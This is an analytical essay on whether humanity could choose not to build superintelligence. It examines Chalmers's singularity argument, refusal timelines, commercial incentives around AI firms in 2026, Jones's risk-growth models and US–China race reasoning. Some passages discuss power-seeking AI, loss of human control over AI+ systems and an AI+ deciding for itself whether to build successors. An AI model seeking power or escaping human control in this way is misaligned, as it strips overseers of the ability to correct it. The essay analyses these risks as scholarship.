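# Could Humanity Choose Not to Build Superintelligence? Human Disinclination as a Defeater of the Singularity Argument

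## The singularity argument and the possibility that people refuse

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level because each generation of machines designs a more intelligent successor. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People discussed the idea mostly outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books, until the philosopher David Chalmers took it up in *The Singularity*, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers (2010) arranged Good's reasoning into premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong.

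Chalmers concluded that superintelligence will exist within centuries unless something prevents the beings able to create it from doing so. People might become able to build machines more intelligent than any human but choose not to, out of fear, moral scruple or lack of interest, and they might stop others from building them. Chalmers gave this possibility only a few paragraphs, but he thought it was more likely to prove the forecast wrong than war, accident or shortage. He also thought that considerations internal to artificial intelligence could not rule it out. Even if engineers can establish that a machine is feasible, whether anyone will want it, pay for it or permit it depends on people and their institutions.

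### The premises and their time frames

Chalmers works with three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a critic who doubts that machines could be conscious, or could really understand anything, has not yet touched the argument. It runs as follows:

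1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" combines one "before long" and two "soon after"s, so he also takes it to mean within centuries, allowing an extra century or so. He chose these long periods to be cautious. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Writing in 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at over one half.

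His main argument for premise 1 relies on brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes on a computer. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it, and that an emulation would be AI. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

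Premise 2 rests on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, since anyone who has a learning algorithm that produces AI can probably improve the algorithm. Brain emulation does not, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, but Chalmers expects emulations to speed up the search for an extendible method.

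For premise 3, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Gains then compound, so if each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. He expects later generations to follow quickly because they would run on faster hardware than a brain.

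### What "absent defeaters" means

Each of these supporting arguments ends in a capacity. People will be *able* to emulate a brain, *able* to extend the method, and a machine will be *able* to design a better machine. None of that yet implies that anyone does so. Chalmers closes the gap with a principle that he puts in a footnote: whoever has the capacity to do a thing will do it, given sufficient motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. In symbols, with C for capacity, M for sufficient motivation, F for favourable circumstances and D for the deed:

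C and M and F → D

The principle implies that whenever someone could have built a more intelligent system but did not (C holds and D fails), either M or F fails. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacities to create intelligent systems. A motivational defeater is a missing or contrary motivation (M fails), and a situational defeater is an unfavourable circumstance (F fails), such as a nuclear war that sets technology back or a shortage of energy or money. He admits that the boundary of situational defeaters is blurry, since one could also describe a severe shortage as a lack of capacity.

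Chalmers defines a defeater narrowly, as something that blocks the use of a capacity that exists, so his hedged conclusion amounts to more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. If intelligence has a ceiling a little above the human level, or if cleverer machines are no better at designing machines, then the capacity is missing and a premise is false. Chalmers calls these structural obstacles, not defeaters. He treats the correlation obstacle separately. In that case, some ability such as programming amplifies itself from one generation to the next but brings along few of the other abilities that people care about. Someone who expects humanity to refuse need not believe in any of these obstacles, and can accept all three premises as Chalmers wrote them while still expecting no superintelligence.

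Chalmers divides motivational defeaters into disinclination, which is not wanting to build greater-than-human AI for whatever reason, and active prevention, which is stopping others from building it, for example by legal, financial or military means. "Motivational" is a slightly odd label for active prevention, because a laboratory that wants to go ahead but is stopped by force is held back by circumstance. The label makes sense if the motivation is that of humanity as a whole, in which those who object have prevailed over those who do not. Two years later, in his answer to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers described motivational defeaters as disinterest or a decision not to create successor systems, and did not list prevention separately.

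Disinterest in building superintelligence, though, has different consequences from a decision against it. People who think the project is dangerous have a reason to stop others from pursuing it, while people who merely find it boring or too expensive do not. So only opposition can lead to active prevention, and if most people are indifferent, a determined minority is free to try to build it.

Chalmers wrote little about how likely people are to refuse. He regarded defeaters as a more serious obstacle to the singularity than any structural or correlational one, and thought that "the most likely" defeaters "are motivational". But he immediately added that it is "far from obvious that there will be defeaters", and concluded that people should take the singularity very seriously. He called it possible that most humans will become disinclined to create AI or AI+ as the singularity approaches,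 and entirely possible that some will actively prevent it, though it is "not obvious that such prevention could be successful indefinitely". He gave no probabilities, and motivational defeaters could be the most likely kind and still be improbable. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter took a similar view in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where he agreed with Chalmers and called disinclination the "most (but not very) likely defeater".

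### Where on the path a refusal could fall

Chalmers notes that defeaters can arise at any stage: before AI exists, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++. The prospects for human refusal differ between these stages. Before AI exists, people do all the designing, so if they stop, the work stops. Between AI and AI+, they may work with machines of about their own ability, but the decision can still be theirs. Once AI+ exists, the machines are the better designers, by Good's reasoning. To refuse at that point, people would have to control systems more intelligent than themselves, and Chalmers considers the reply that a single AI+ bent on creating greater AI+ could make the rest inevitable if it came first. His remarks on human reluctance and prohibitions mention only AI and AI+, which is consistent with refusal being harder after AI+ exists.

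AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, either because people designed them to or because they judged successors to be against their interests. The motives of machines are a separate subject from human refusal.

A refusal before AI and a refusal between AI and AI+ also differ in what people give up. Refusing before AI means going without machines of human-level intelligence, while refusing between AI and AI+ means keeping those machines, with whatever scientific and economic use they have, and forgoing only the next step. The later refusal is a smaller sacrifice, but it leaves AI+ within reach. By premise 2, people would already have a method that they could extend within decades, and they would have to keep refusing to extend it.

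### Scope: the systems a refusal must cover

To defeat the forecast, a refusal has to cover the right systems, bind everyone able to build them, and last. Scope is the least obvious requirement, because Chalmers's argument leaves open how AI will come about. He thought direct programming, in which people write the program from scratch, was an unlikely route, but he didn't rule out brain emulation, artificial evolution or machine learning. A law against one technique would leave the others lawful. His definition of AI+ also includes some systems that few people would think of as AI. He counts brains with implants and minds extended by technology as artificial if their non-biological parts contribute to their thinking, and as AI+ if they are also more intelligent than any present-day human. An enhanced person might then find further enhancements that ordinary people could not. Chalmers suspected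 that the speed and architecture of brains with a biological core would make them a first stage at best, but a first stage is enough to restart the process that a refusal was meant to halt.

Limiting AI to human-level intelligence would not be safe either. Chalmers points out that the recursive path could in principle begin lower down, with a system well below human intelligence overall that could improve itself or design a better system, which could then do the same. He thought it unclear whether such systems exist below the human level. But he also showed how to restate the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated version requires some capacity G, such as programming ability, that meets three conditions: people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, an increase in G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G, and enough G produces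 some other capacity H that matters to people. A ban on machines with superhuman *general* intelligence could therefore permit a narrow system that starts the recursive process. If Chalmers is right about G, a ban has to prevent self-amplification, and comparing a system's general intelligence with a human's is only a rough guide to where that begins.

A refusal could therefore still permit a great deal of software, including very useful software, that has no prospect of designing a better version of itself. It might also permit highly intelligent systems that answer questions or carry out set tasks but have no goals of their own, though Chalmers, who considered this option as a safety measure, doubted that it would hold. Such limited systems might not be feasible if the best route to intelligence is through general intelligence. Even if they are feasible, he expected AI with capacities like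 those of humans to arrive eventually by another route, such as emulation. People who adopted this partial refusal would have to monitor all those routes as well.

### Reach: the people it must bind

The capacity principle applies to each agent separately. Humanity has the capacity to build AI+ as soon as one company, state or group does, and AI+ will be built as soon as one such party also has the motive and favourable circumstances. Humanity therefore refuses only if every party with the capacity lacks either the motive or favourable circumstances. Active prevention matters because an effective prohibition stops parties that still want to build AI+.

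Chalmers imagines that most humans will be disinclined to build superintelligence, but that is not enough if the rest include anyone able to build it. Those with the ability may be far fewer than humanity as a whole, though. A billion enthusiasts without the means can affect the outcome only through the laws and governments they support, and an engineer who is the only person able to complete a project can stop it by refusing. How widely the disinclination must be shared therefore depends on how many parties could build the system at a given time. If only one of them abstains, another may build it first. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that another country might do so if the United States tried to prevent superintelligence.

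As the parties change, each new cohort of researchers, managers and heads of government must also be unwilling to build superintelligence, or be constrained by others who are. A refusal that lasts a century has to survive three or four changes of generation, and the later generations will not have made the original choice and may not share the fears behind it.

### Duration: how long it must last

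Chalmers's time frames determine how long a refusal must last to defeat his forecast. Strictly speaking, no halt can falsify his premises, because each contains the words "absent defeaters" and a halt is a defeater. A more useful test is to remove those words and ask whether the predicted events still happen on time. If they do, the refusal has delayed superintelligence without defeating the forecast.

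Chalmers's remarks give rough lengths for the argument's time phrases. The two "soon after"s add about a century to his total, so each means about fifty years. For "before long", his 2012 reply allows the rest of this century for simulating individual brain cells, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its environment. He calls these seat-of-the-pants estimates. Together they come to roughly three hundred years. With the century for the two "soon after"s, that makes about four hundred years, so the conclusion should come true by about 2410, counting from 2010.

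Let a, b and c be the years that the three steps would take if nobody refused, and let h be the length of a halt that begins when AI already exists. AI+ still comes "soon after" AI if b + h is no more than 50, and the conclusion still comes true on time if a + b + c + h is no more than 400. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would arrive in 2100 and each later step would take ten years, so that a is 90 and b and c are 10. Then a halt of more than 40 years would make AI+ too late to count as "soon after" AI, but the conclusion would be false only if the halt lasted more than 290 years.

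| Halt beginning in 2100, when AI exists | AI+ arrives | AI++ arrives | AI+ "soon after" AI (by 2150)? | AI++ "before too long" (by 2410)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2110 | 2120 | Yes | Yes |
| Six months | 2110–11 | 2120–21 | Yes | Yes |
| Ten years | 2120 | 2130 | Yes | Yes |
| Sixty years | 2170 | 2180 | No | Yes |
| Three hundred years | 2410 | 2420 | No | No |

A pause of six months or ten years thus falsifies none of the premises. It may be well worth having for other reasons, such as giving safety research more time, but it is not a defeater on this timescale. A sixty-year halt after human-level AI would be an extraordinary political achievement and would make premise 2 false as a prediction with a deadline, but superintelligence would still arrive more than two centuries before the limit. A sixty-year halt *before* human-level AI would not falsify even one premise, because AI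 would then arrive in 2160 and "before long" extends to about 2310.

The sooner AI would arrive without a refusal, the longer a refusal has to last to defeat the forecast, because an earlier arrival leaves more room for delay. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2030, the date Kurzweil gave, and the later steps were unchanged, the halt would have to exceed 360 years. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2300, a halt of a little over 90 years would be enough.

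The calculation also assumes that nothing useful happens during a halt, which favors the refusers. Hutter thought it very difficult, though not impossible, to resist technology or market forces, and cited the slow climate change negotiations as an example. He thought preventing research on human-level AI would be similarly hard, and preventing the development of faster computers harder still. If computers and brain science kept improving while AI research stopped, the remaining steps would take less time once work resumed, making the overall delay shorter. This effect would be smaller if Chalmers is right that software, not hardware, is the main bottleneck.

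His doubt that prevention could succeed "indefinitely" carries a little less weight given these figures. Prevention has to last forever only if the goal is that superintelligence never exist. A prohibition that collapsed after four hundred years would still have defeated the dated conclusion. Most states have not existed that long, so this concession matters to the logic of the argument but has little practical use for legislators.

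### How critics treated the possibility

Refusal received little attention in the debate that followed. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article, by philosophers, AI researchers, a physicist, an economist and others. In his reply, Chalmers counted about seven authors as wholehearted sceptics and three as mildly sceptical. Most of the doubts he answered concern what machines can be. Sceptics argued that intelligence depends on understanding, a body or a culture that AI would lack, that brains are too complex to emulate, or that a series of ever smaller improvements converges on a limit. In his account of the 26 papers, nobody argues that people will be able to build superintelligence but will choose not to.

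Two of Chalmers's commentators came close to discussing whether people might refuse to build such systems. The philosopher Jesse Prinz expected a situational defeater. He thought that humanity probably lives in a simulation whose makers will end it before humans can threaten them, or else that humanity will destroy itself by more ordinary means such as disease or weapons. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would watch for and prevent further attempts at AI+ until people understood the risks better. This would be active prevention, but it would be temporary, and people would first have to build the machine that carried it out. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so an ordinary system one level higher would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready. He allowed that an enormous amount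 of coordination might avoid the problem but doubted that it was feasible.

Chalmers did not pursue the question of human motives either. He restated the defeaters in parentheses and told Prinz that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity if no defeater appears. Hutter named disinclination as the most likely defeater, but assumed for the rest of his paper that there would be no defeaters. An author can defend the conclusion without estimating how likely defeaters are, because the conclusion already includes the condition "absent defeaters".

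Later criticism has also focused on objections other than refusal. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sorted existing responses into those that question the concept of general intelligence and those that deny that machines will reach the human level any time soon. He then added his own objection, that the growth Chalmers's argument requires is implausible. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. To keep computer hardware doubling on schedule from 1971 to 2014, for example, the semiconductor industry had to overcome an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. All these objections are reasons to think the capacity for superintelligence will be missing or slow to arrive, so they bear on refusal only indirectly. There may be no superintelligence to refuse if Thorstad is right, and even if he is only partly right, the steps after AI will be slow, which by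 the calculation above shortens the halt needed.

One early dismissal did address disinclination by name, arguing in a single sentence that it is unlikely to last because humans are enormously curious and human-level AI could bring power to its creators. This is a persuasive reply to indifference. It is hard to picture several centuries in which nobody able to build such a machine finds the prospect interesting or profitable, and because of the reach requirement, a few such people would be enough. But the argument treats disinclination as a lack of interest and leaves out people who are interested but also afraid, whose curiosity does not settle what they will do. The desire for power could also lead a government to forbid such a machine, if it expected to lose power to the machine or to the company that owned it.

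## Commercial incentives to build

Money may be a steadier motive for building superintelligence than curiosity or the desire for power. The commercial reply to the idea of a refusal runs as follows:

1. More capable AI earns more for whoever sells it.
2. The people who decide whether to build it collect those earnings.
3. People who can earn a great deal by building something will build it.
4. Therefore they will build more and more capable AI, up to and including superintelligence.

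In terms of Chalmers's capacity principle, commercial incentives supply the motivation, and only a few developers need to be motivated. This does not show that circumstances will stay favourable, since governments can forbid firms to build superintelligence.

### Carlsmith's premise

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes a more careful version of the claim about incentives as the second of its six premises. The premise concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand the world well enough to foresee the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Carlsmith put the chance that such systems would become possible and affordable by 2070 at 65 percent.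 If they did, he thought it 80 percent likely that there would be strong incentives to build them, so his estimate for both together is 52 percent.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people will pay a lot for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fireproof ones. Likewise, firms might build planning systems because planning is useful, because the cheapest training methods produce it, or because it emerges in any sufficiently sophisticated system, even if no one intends it. Carlsmith gave most weight to usefulness. Running a business or a research programme is largely a matter of choosing actions by their expected results, so software that can't do this can't do much of the work.

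The remaining 20 percent mostly reflects his doubt that planning and strategic understanding are as useful as they seem, since software has often mastered a task without the abilities humans use for it. It has little to do with refusal. His 80 percent is therefore the probability that a motive exists, and a later premise covers the decision to use such systems. He assumed that at least some people would "barrel ahead anyway", but he did not separately estimate whether they could be stopped. The systems he considered need not be superintelligent, or even match humans in every ability. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimates had shifted, but he gave a new figure only for the overall risk of catastrophe by 2070, which rose from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent.

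### The sums at stake in 2026

When Carlsmith wrote, the incentive was mostly a forecast. In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the first leading AI developer to list on a stock exchange. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and a private sale of shares raised another $26 billion. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, and $1.1 trillion without them. It was the largest stock-market debut by initial size, though Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) notes that SpaceX's June listing eventually reached $85.7 billion, after underwriters took up extra shares.

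Anthropic reported an annual run rate of $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. A run rate is an unaudited projection of recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.6 billion in the same period a year earlier, though interim results don't normally receive a full audit either. The evidence for OpenAI, its closest rival, is weaker. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which an unnamed source said that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment.

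Profits are much smaller than revenues. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, after a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier. Computing is the main expense. Cloud companies and chipmakers have raised hundreds of billions of dollars for their own spending plans, and Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). That is about eleven times its run rate, though only $70.7 billion falls due within a year. A company with such obligations has to keep growing to meet them.

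Past investment thus becomes another motive to build. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post, expresses concern that the two leading companies were driven by competition and by the need to pay off debts and justify their valuations. This dependence on investors also makes the motive less stable than the investment totals suggest. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. A month later, after technology shares fell, some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion. If investors lost faith, development could slow sharply without anyone refusing to build. In Chalmers's terms, the resulting shortage of money would be a situational defeater.

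### Profit from superintelligence and from lesser systems

All this revenue comes from systems that fall short of superintelligence in Chalmers's sense. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes software. A law that banned only superintelligence would still let Anthropic sell Claude Code. But the firms would lose some of their expected growth. Investors have already paid for that growth, since $1.5 trillion is more than eighteen times Anthropic's run rate.

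A company can achieve that growth without building ever more intelligent models, by selling its existing ones to more customers. OpenAI told investors that price cuts on its cheaper models had increased their use. Carlsmith describes how a firm might automate even a chief executive's planning with specialised programs. One would propose plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, and a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. People could do some of the checking. But he points out that the programs may together act as a planner, and he thinks it plausible that firms will want to automate the human checking too as it becomes the slowest part of the system.

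Programming is also Chalmers's example of a self-amplifying ability. A firm that improves a coding agent to sell it to software companies is also improving a tool for building the agent's successor. The commercial motive is therefore strong at each small step, and a firm could reach superintelligence through many such steps without expecting superintelligence itself to be profitable. It is doubtful that it would be, because owners who lost control of such a machine would probably not keep collecting its earnings.

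### The people who decide and the people at risk

The second premise, that those who decide collect the earnings, is largely true of Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. But the company separates ownership from control. A founders' entity casts 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through shares that carry no economic rights, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Amazon and Google together own 28.4 percent in non-voting shares. Because outside investors cannot outvote the founders on general matters, the founders are freer to forgo profit than the managers of an ordinary company, though doing so would lose them a great deal of their own money.

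Carlsmith faced a smaller version of this conflict when he took a job at Anthropic. In the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that employees with equity, especially the leadership, lose money when they decide in favour of safety, and could lose a lot if they decide to drop out of the race. He planned to accept the equity anyway, partly to donate and partly for his own security and family, and said he might give it up later. Another employee replied that equity hardly affected their judgement, and a reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. Neither could prove the point, and this difficulty is why conflict-of-interest rules seldom rely on self-reports.

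In the same post, Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future, and he held that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Carlsmith's 2021 report compares the problem to climate change, where emitters do not pay for most of the damage they cause.

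In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones takes about $10 million as a typical value for the life of a 40-year-old American, inferred from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, a 1 percent chance of killing about 340 million Americans has an expected cost of roughly $34 trillion, more than twenty times investors' valuation of Anthropic. Adjusting for age would not close a gap that large, though a value inferred from small individual risks may not apply to the death of a whole population.

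Unlike most polluters, builders would also die in such a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives two reasons this may not deter them. First, any single decision to release a system may add only a little to the total risk, even if many decisions together add a lot. Second, people have often risked their lives for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery.

It is easier to make a firm pay for the ordinary accidents it causes. Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Drug companies also compete hard to be first, yet they have not abandoned safety, possibly because customers, regulators and courts punish those that do. But liability works less well as the harm grows. A company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim.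 Laws to prevent the worst outcomes therefore have to apply before the damage occurs, through licences, required tests or prohibitions.

Firms do not collect all the benefits of AI either. If AI cured cancer, most of the gain would go to patients. A society that weighed all the costs and benefits might therefore still want to take a risk that its companies are taking for selfish reasons.

### Weighing growth against extinction

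Jones's paper asks when it should. In his first model, a society decides for how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Consumption per person grows at rate g while the AI runs, and each year carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Starting from consumption c₀, the results are:

consumption: c = c₀e^(gT)

probability of survival: S = e^(−δT)

The society maximises S × u(c), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c and being dead counts as zero. It gains from running the AI a little longer as long as

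δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. The left side of the inequality is the expected loss from another year of AI, and the right side is the growth it brings. v rises as people get richer, because life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. When the two sides are equal, the society should switch the AI off.

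How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones writes as γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic: every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, which has no upper limit. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling.

Jones supposes that AI brings 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, a risk figure he says he made up for illustration. The society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, v rises by 4 only when consumption has multiplied by e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With γ = 2, and today's consumption set to 1, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57 percent. The society stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent.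 With γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the expected loss exceeds the growth from the start, and the society should never switch the AI on under any of these curvatures.

In a second model, the society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones calculates the largest extinction risk worth taking, both for 10 percent growth and for a singularity that immediately makes consumption infinite. He calculates each case with and without medical advances that halve mortality, doubling life expectancy.

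| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ = 2, infinite wealth adds little utility because people are already near the maximum. Today's utility is 6 out of a possible 7, so unlimited consumption would add only one-seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting for time and mortality, so the acceptable risk is one-fourteenth, or 7.1 percent.

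Jones compares advanced AI with no such AI, but a society could also keep systems that fall short of superintelligence. The more people gain from those systems, the less reason they have to risk building superintelligence. If lesser systems already brought 10 percent growth safely, the starting growth rate in Jones's formula would rise from 2 to 10 percent, and the acceptable risk of a singularity would fall from 7.1 to 2.4 percent when γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.7 percent when γ = 3.

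Longer lives are the best argument for taking the risk of building superintelligence. They don't lose value as people get richer, and a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. Carlsmith estimates the risk of catastrophe at more than 10 percent, also counting the permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe. A society with γ of 2 or 3 would not accept that risk for wealth alone, but might accept it if people expected to live twice as long. Giving more weight to the future widens the difference. In one of Jones's examples with γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from a singularity to 3.1 percent without medical gains but raises it to 91 percent with them. If lesser systems could provide the same cures, this argument for superintelligence would no longer hold.

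Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research, which could make it best to wait until the risk is lower. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Those who think extinction is worse would accept less risk than his figures allow. With or without these changes, his model supports waiting only while the risk is too high. A refusal lasting centuries would require either a danger that research could not reduce or objections to superintelligence unrelated to the danger.

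The model also implies that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people, since extra consumption is worth less to them. Anthropic's founders should then be among the most cautious people. If they build anyway, their own consumption is unlikely to be the reason. Carlsmith lists other motives for releasing a risky system, including prestige, the thrill of discovery, solving social problems and preventing someone else from going first.

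The weakest premise in the commercial argument is the third, that people will build something if they can earn a great deal from it. Developers have sometimes delayed their own models, and people have forgone other technologies that promised a profit. Law also helps determine what is profitable. A ban would remove the lawful market for superintelligence and much of investors' reason to finance it, and liability for smaller accidents would make risky models more expensive to sell. Firms with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake have the motive and the means to resist such laws. But a financial interest in AI does not always turn people against restraint. Carlsmith, who expected to receive Anthropic equity, wrote that he supports "the right kind of global prohibition" on developing superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely. He does not run the company, though,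 and the people who do have far more to lose.

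## Military incentives to build

A government could forbid its companies to build superintelligence, even if it would be profitable, but Chalmers's discussion at West Point gives a reason to doubt that it would. The cadets and staff didn't expect the armed forces or any other branch of the US government to try to prevent it, since that would only help a foreign power build it first. Chalmers added that an arms race might follow once governments understood the stakes. On this reasoning, the US government would see some risk in American AI+ but far more in Chinese AI+.

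The argument compares American AI+ with Chinese AI+ and leaves out the possibility that nobody builds it. Suppose, with invented figures, that if the United States does nothing, it has a 70 percent chance of building AI+ first, China has a 20 percent chance, and there is a 10 percent chance that nobody builds it. If the United States prohibits AI+ at home, China's chance rises to 40 percent and the chance that nobody builds it rises to 60 percent. Prohibition doubles the chance of Chinese AI+, as the West Point group feared, but it also cuts the chance of any AI+ from 90 percent to 40 percent. If both American and Chinese AI+ are worse than no AI+, the United States is still better off with prohibition unless it thinks Chinese AI+ is more than three and a half times as bad as its own.

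To justify building, the argument needs three further premises:

1. The rival will build AI+ whatever the United States does.
2. Whoever builds it first will keep control of it.
3. Control of it will bring a decisive advantage over everyone else.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find similar assumptions behind the view that the United States should race to AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is an advantage large enough for complete world domination. But the West Point consensus was a prediction of what the government would do, so it could come true even if all three premises are false, as long as officials believe them.

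### Whether China would build it anyway

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that there was no race to AGI. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and between countries. Developers were also publishing many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be odd if their governments saw those models as the key to world power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still found that China was not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, judging by its public statements and behaviour. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes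 from technology companies, which have their own reasons to oppose regulation. The two papers share two authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Chinese officials' statements fit this picture but don't prove much, since a government with a secret programme could say the same things. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the two countries should work together so that AI serves "the common well-being of the international community", according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The armed forces' interest in AI is better documented. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, though an army can want this without wanting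 superintelligence.

China may also lack the means for now. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was trying to build its own chip industry and was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up. Both could be right, since a country can be far behind in chips but much closer in models.

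The premise is that China will build AI+ regardless of what the United States does, and even good evidence of Chinese ambition would not establish that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one state races, its rival becomes more likely to race, because the rival concludes that it must race too or be dominated. American officials who act on the premise could therefore cause China to build AI+ when it otherwise would not have.

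### Control and advantage

If the first builder loses control of AI+, it matters little which country the builder is from. Haste makes losing control more likely because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, if a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study and work with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it.

Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs the most capable systems to work on, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could also use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if the leading government wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

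Fear of a rival can also lead officials to accept more risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control because losing to the rival seems worse.

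It is also uncertain how much power AI+ would bring. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a "strategic monopoly" that overturns it, for example by locating hidden submarines or stopping incoming missiles. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence-assisted efforts to do this.

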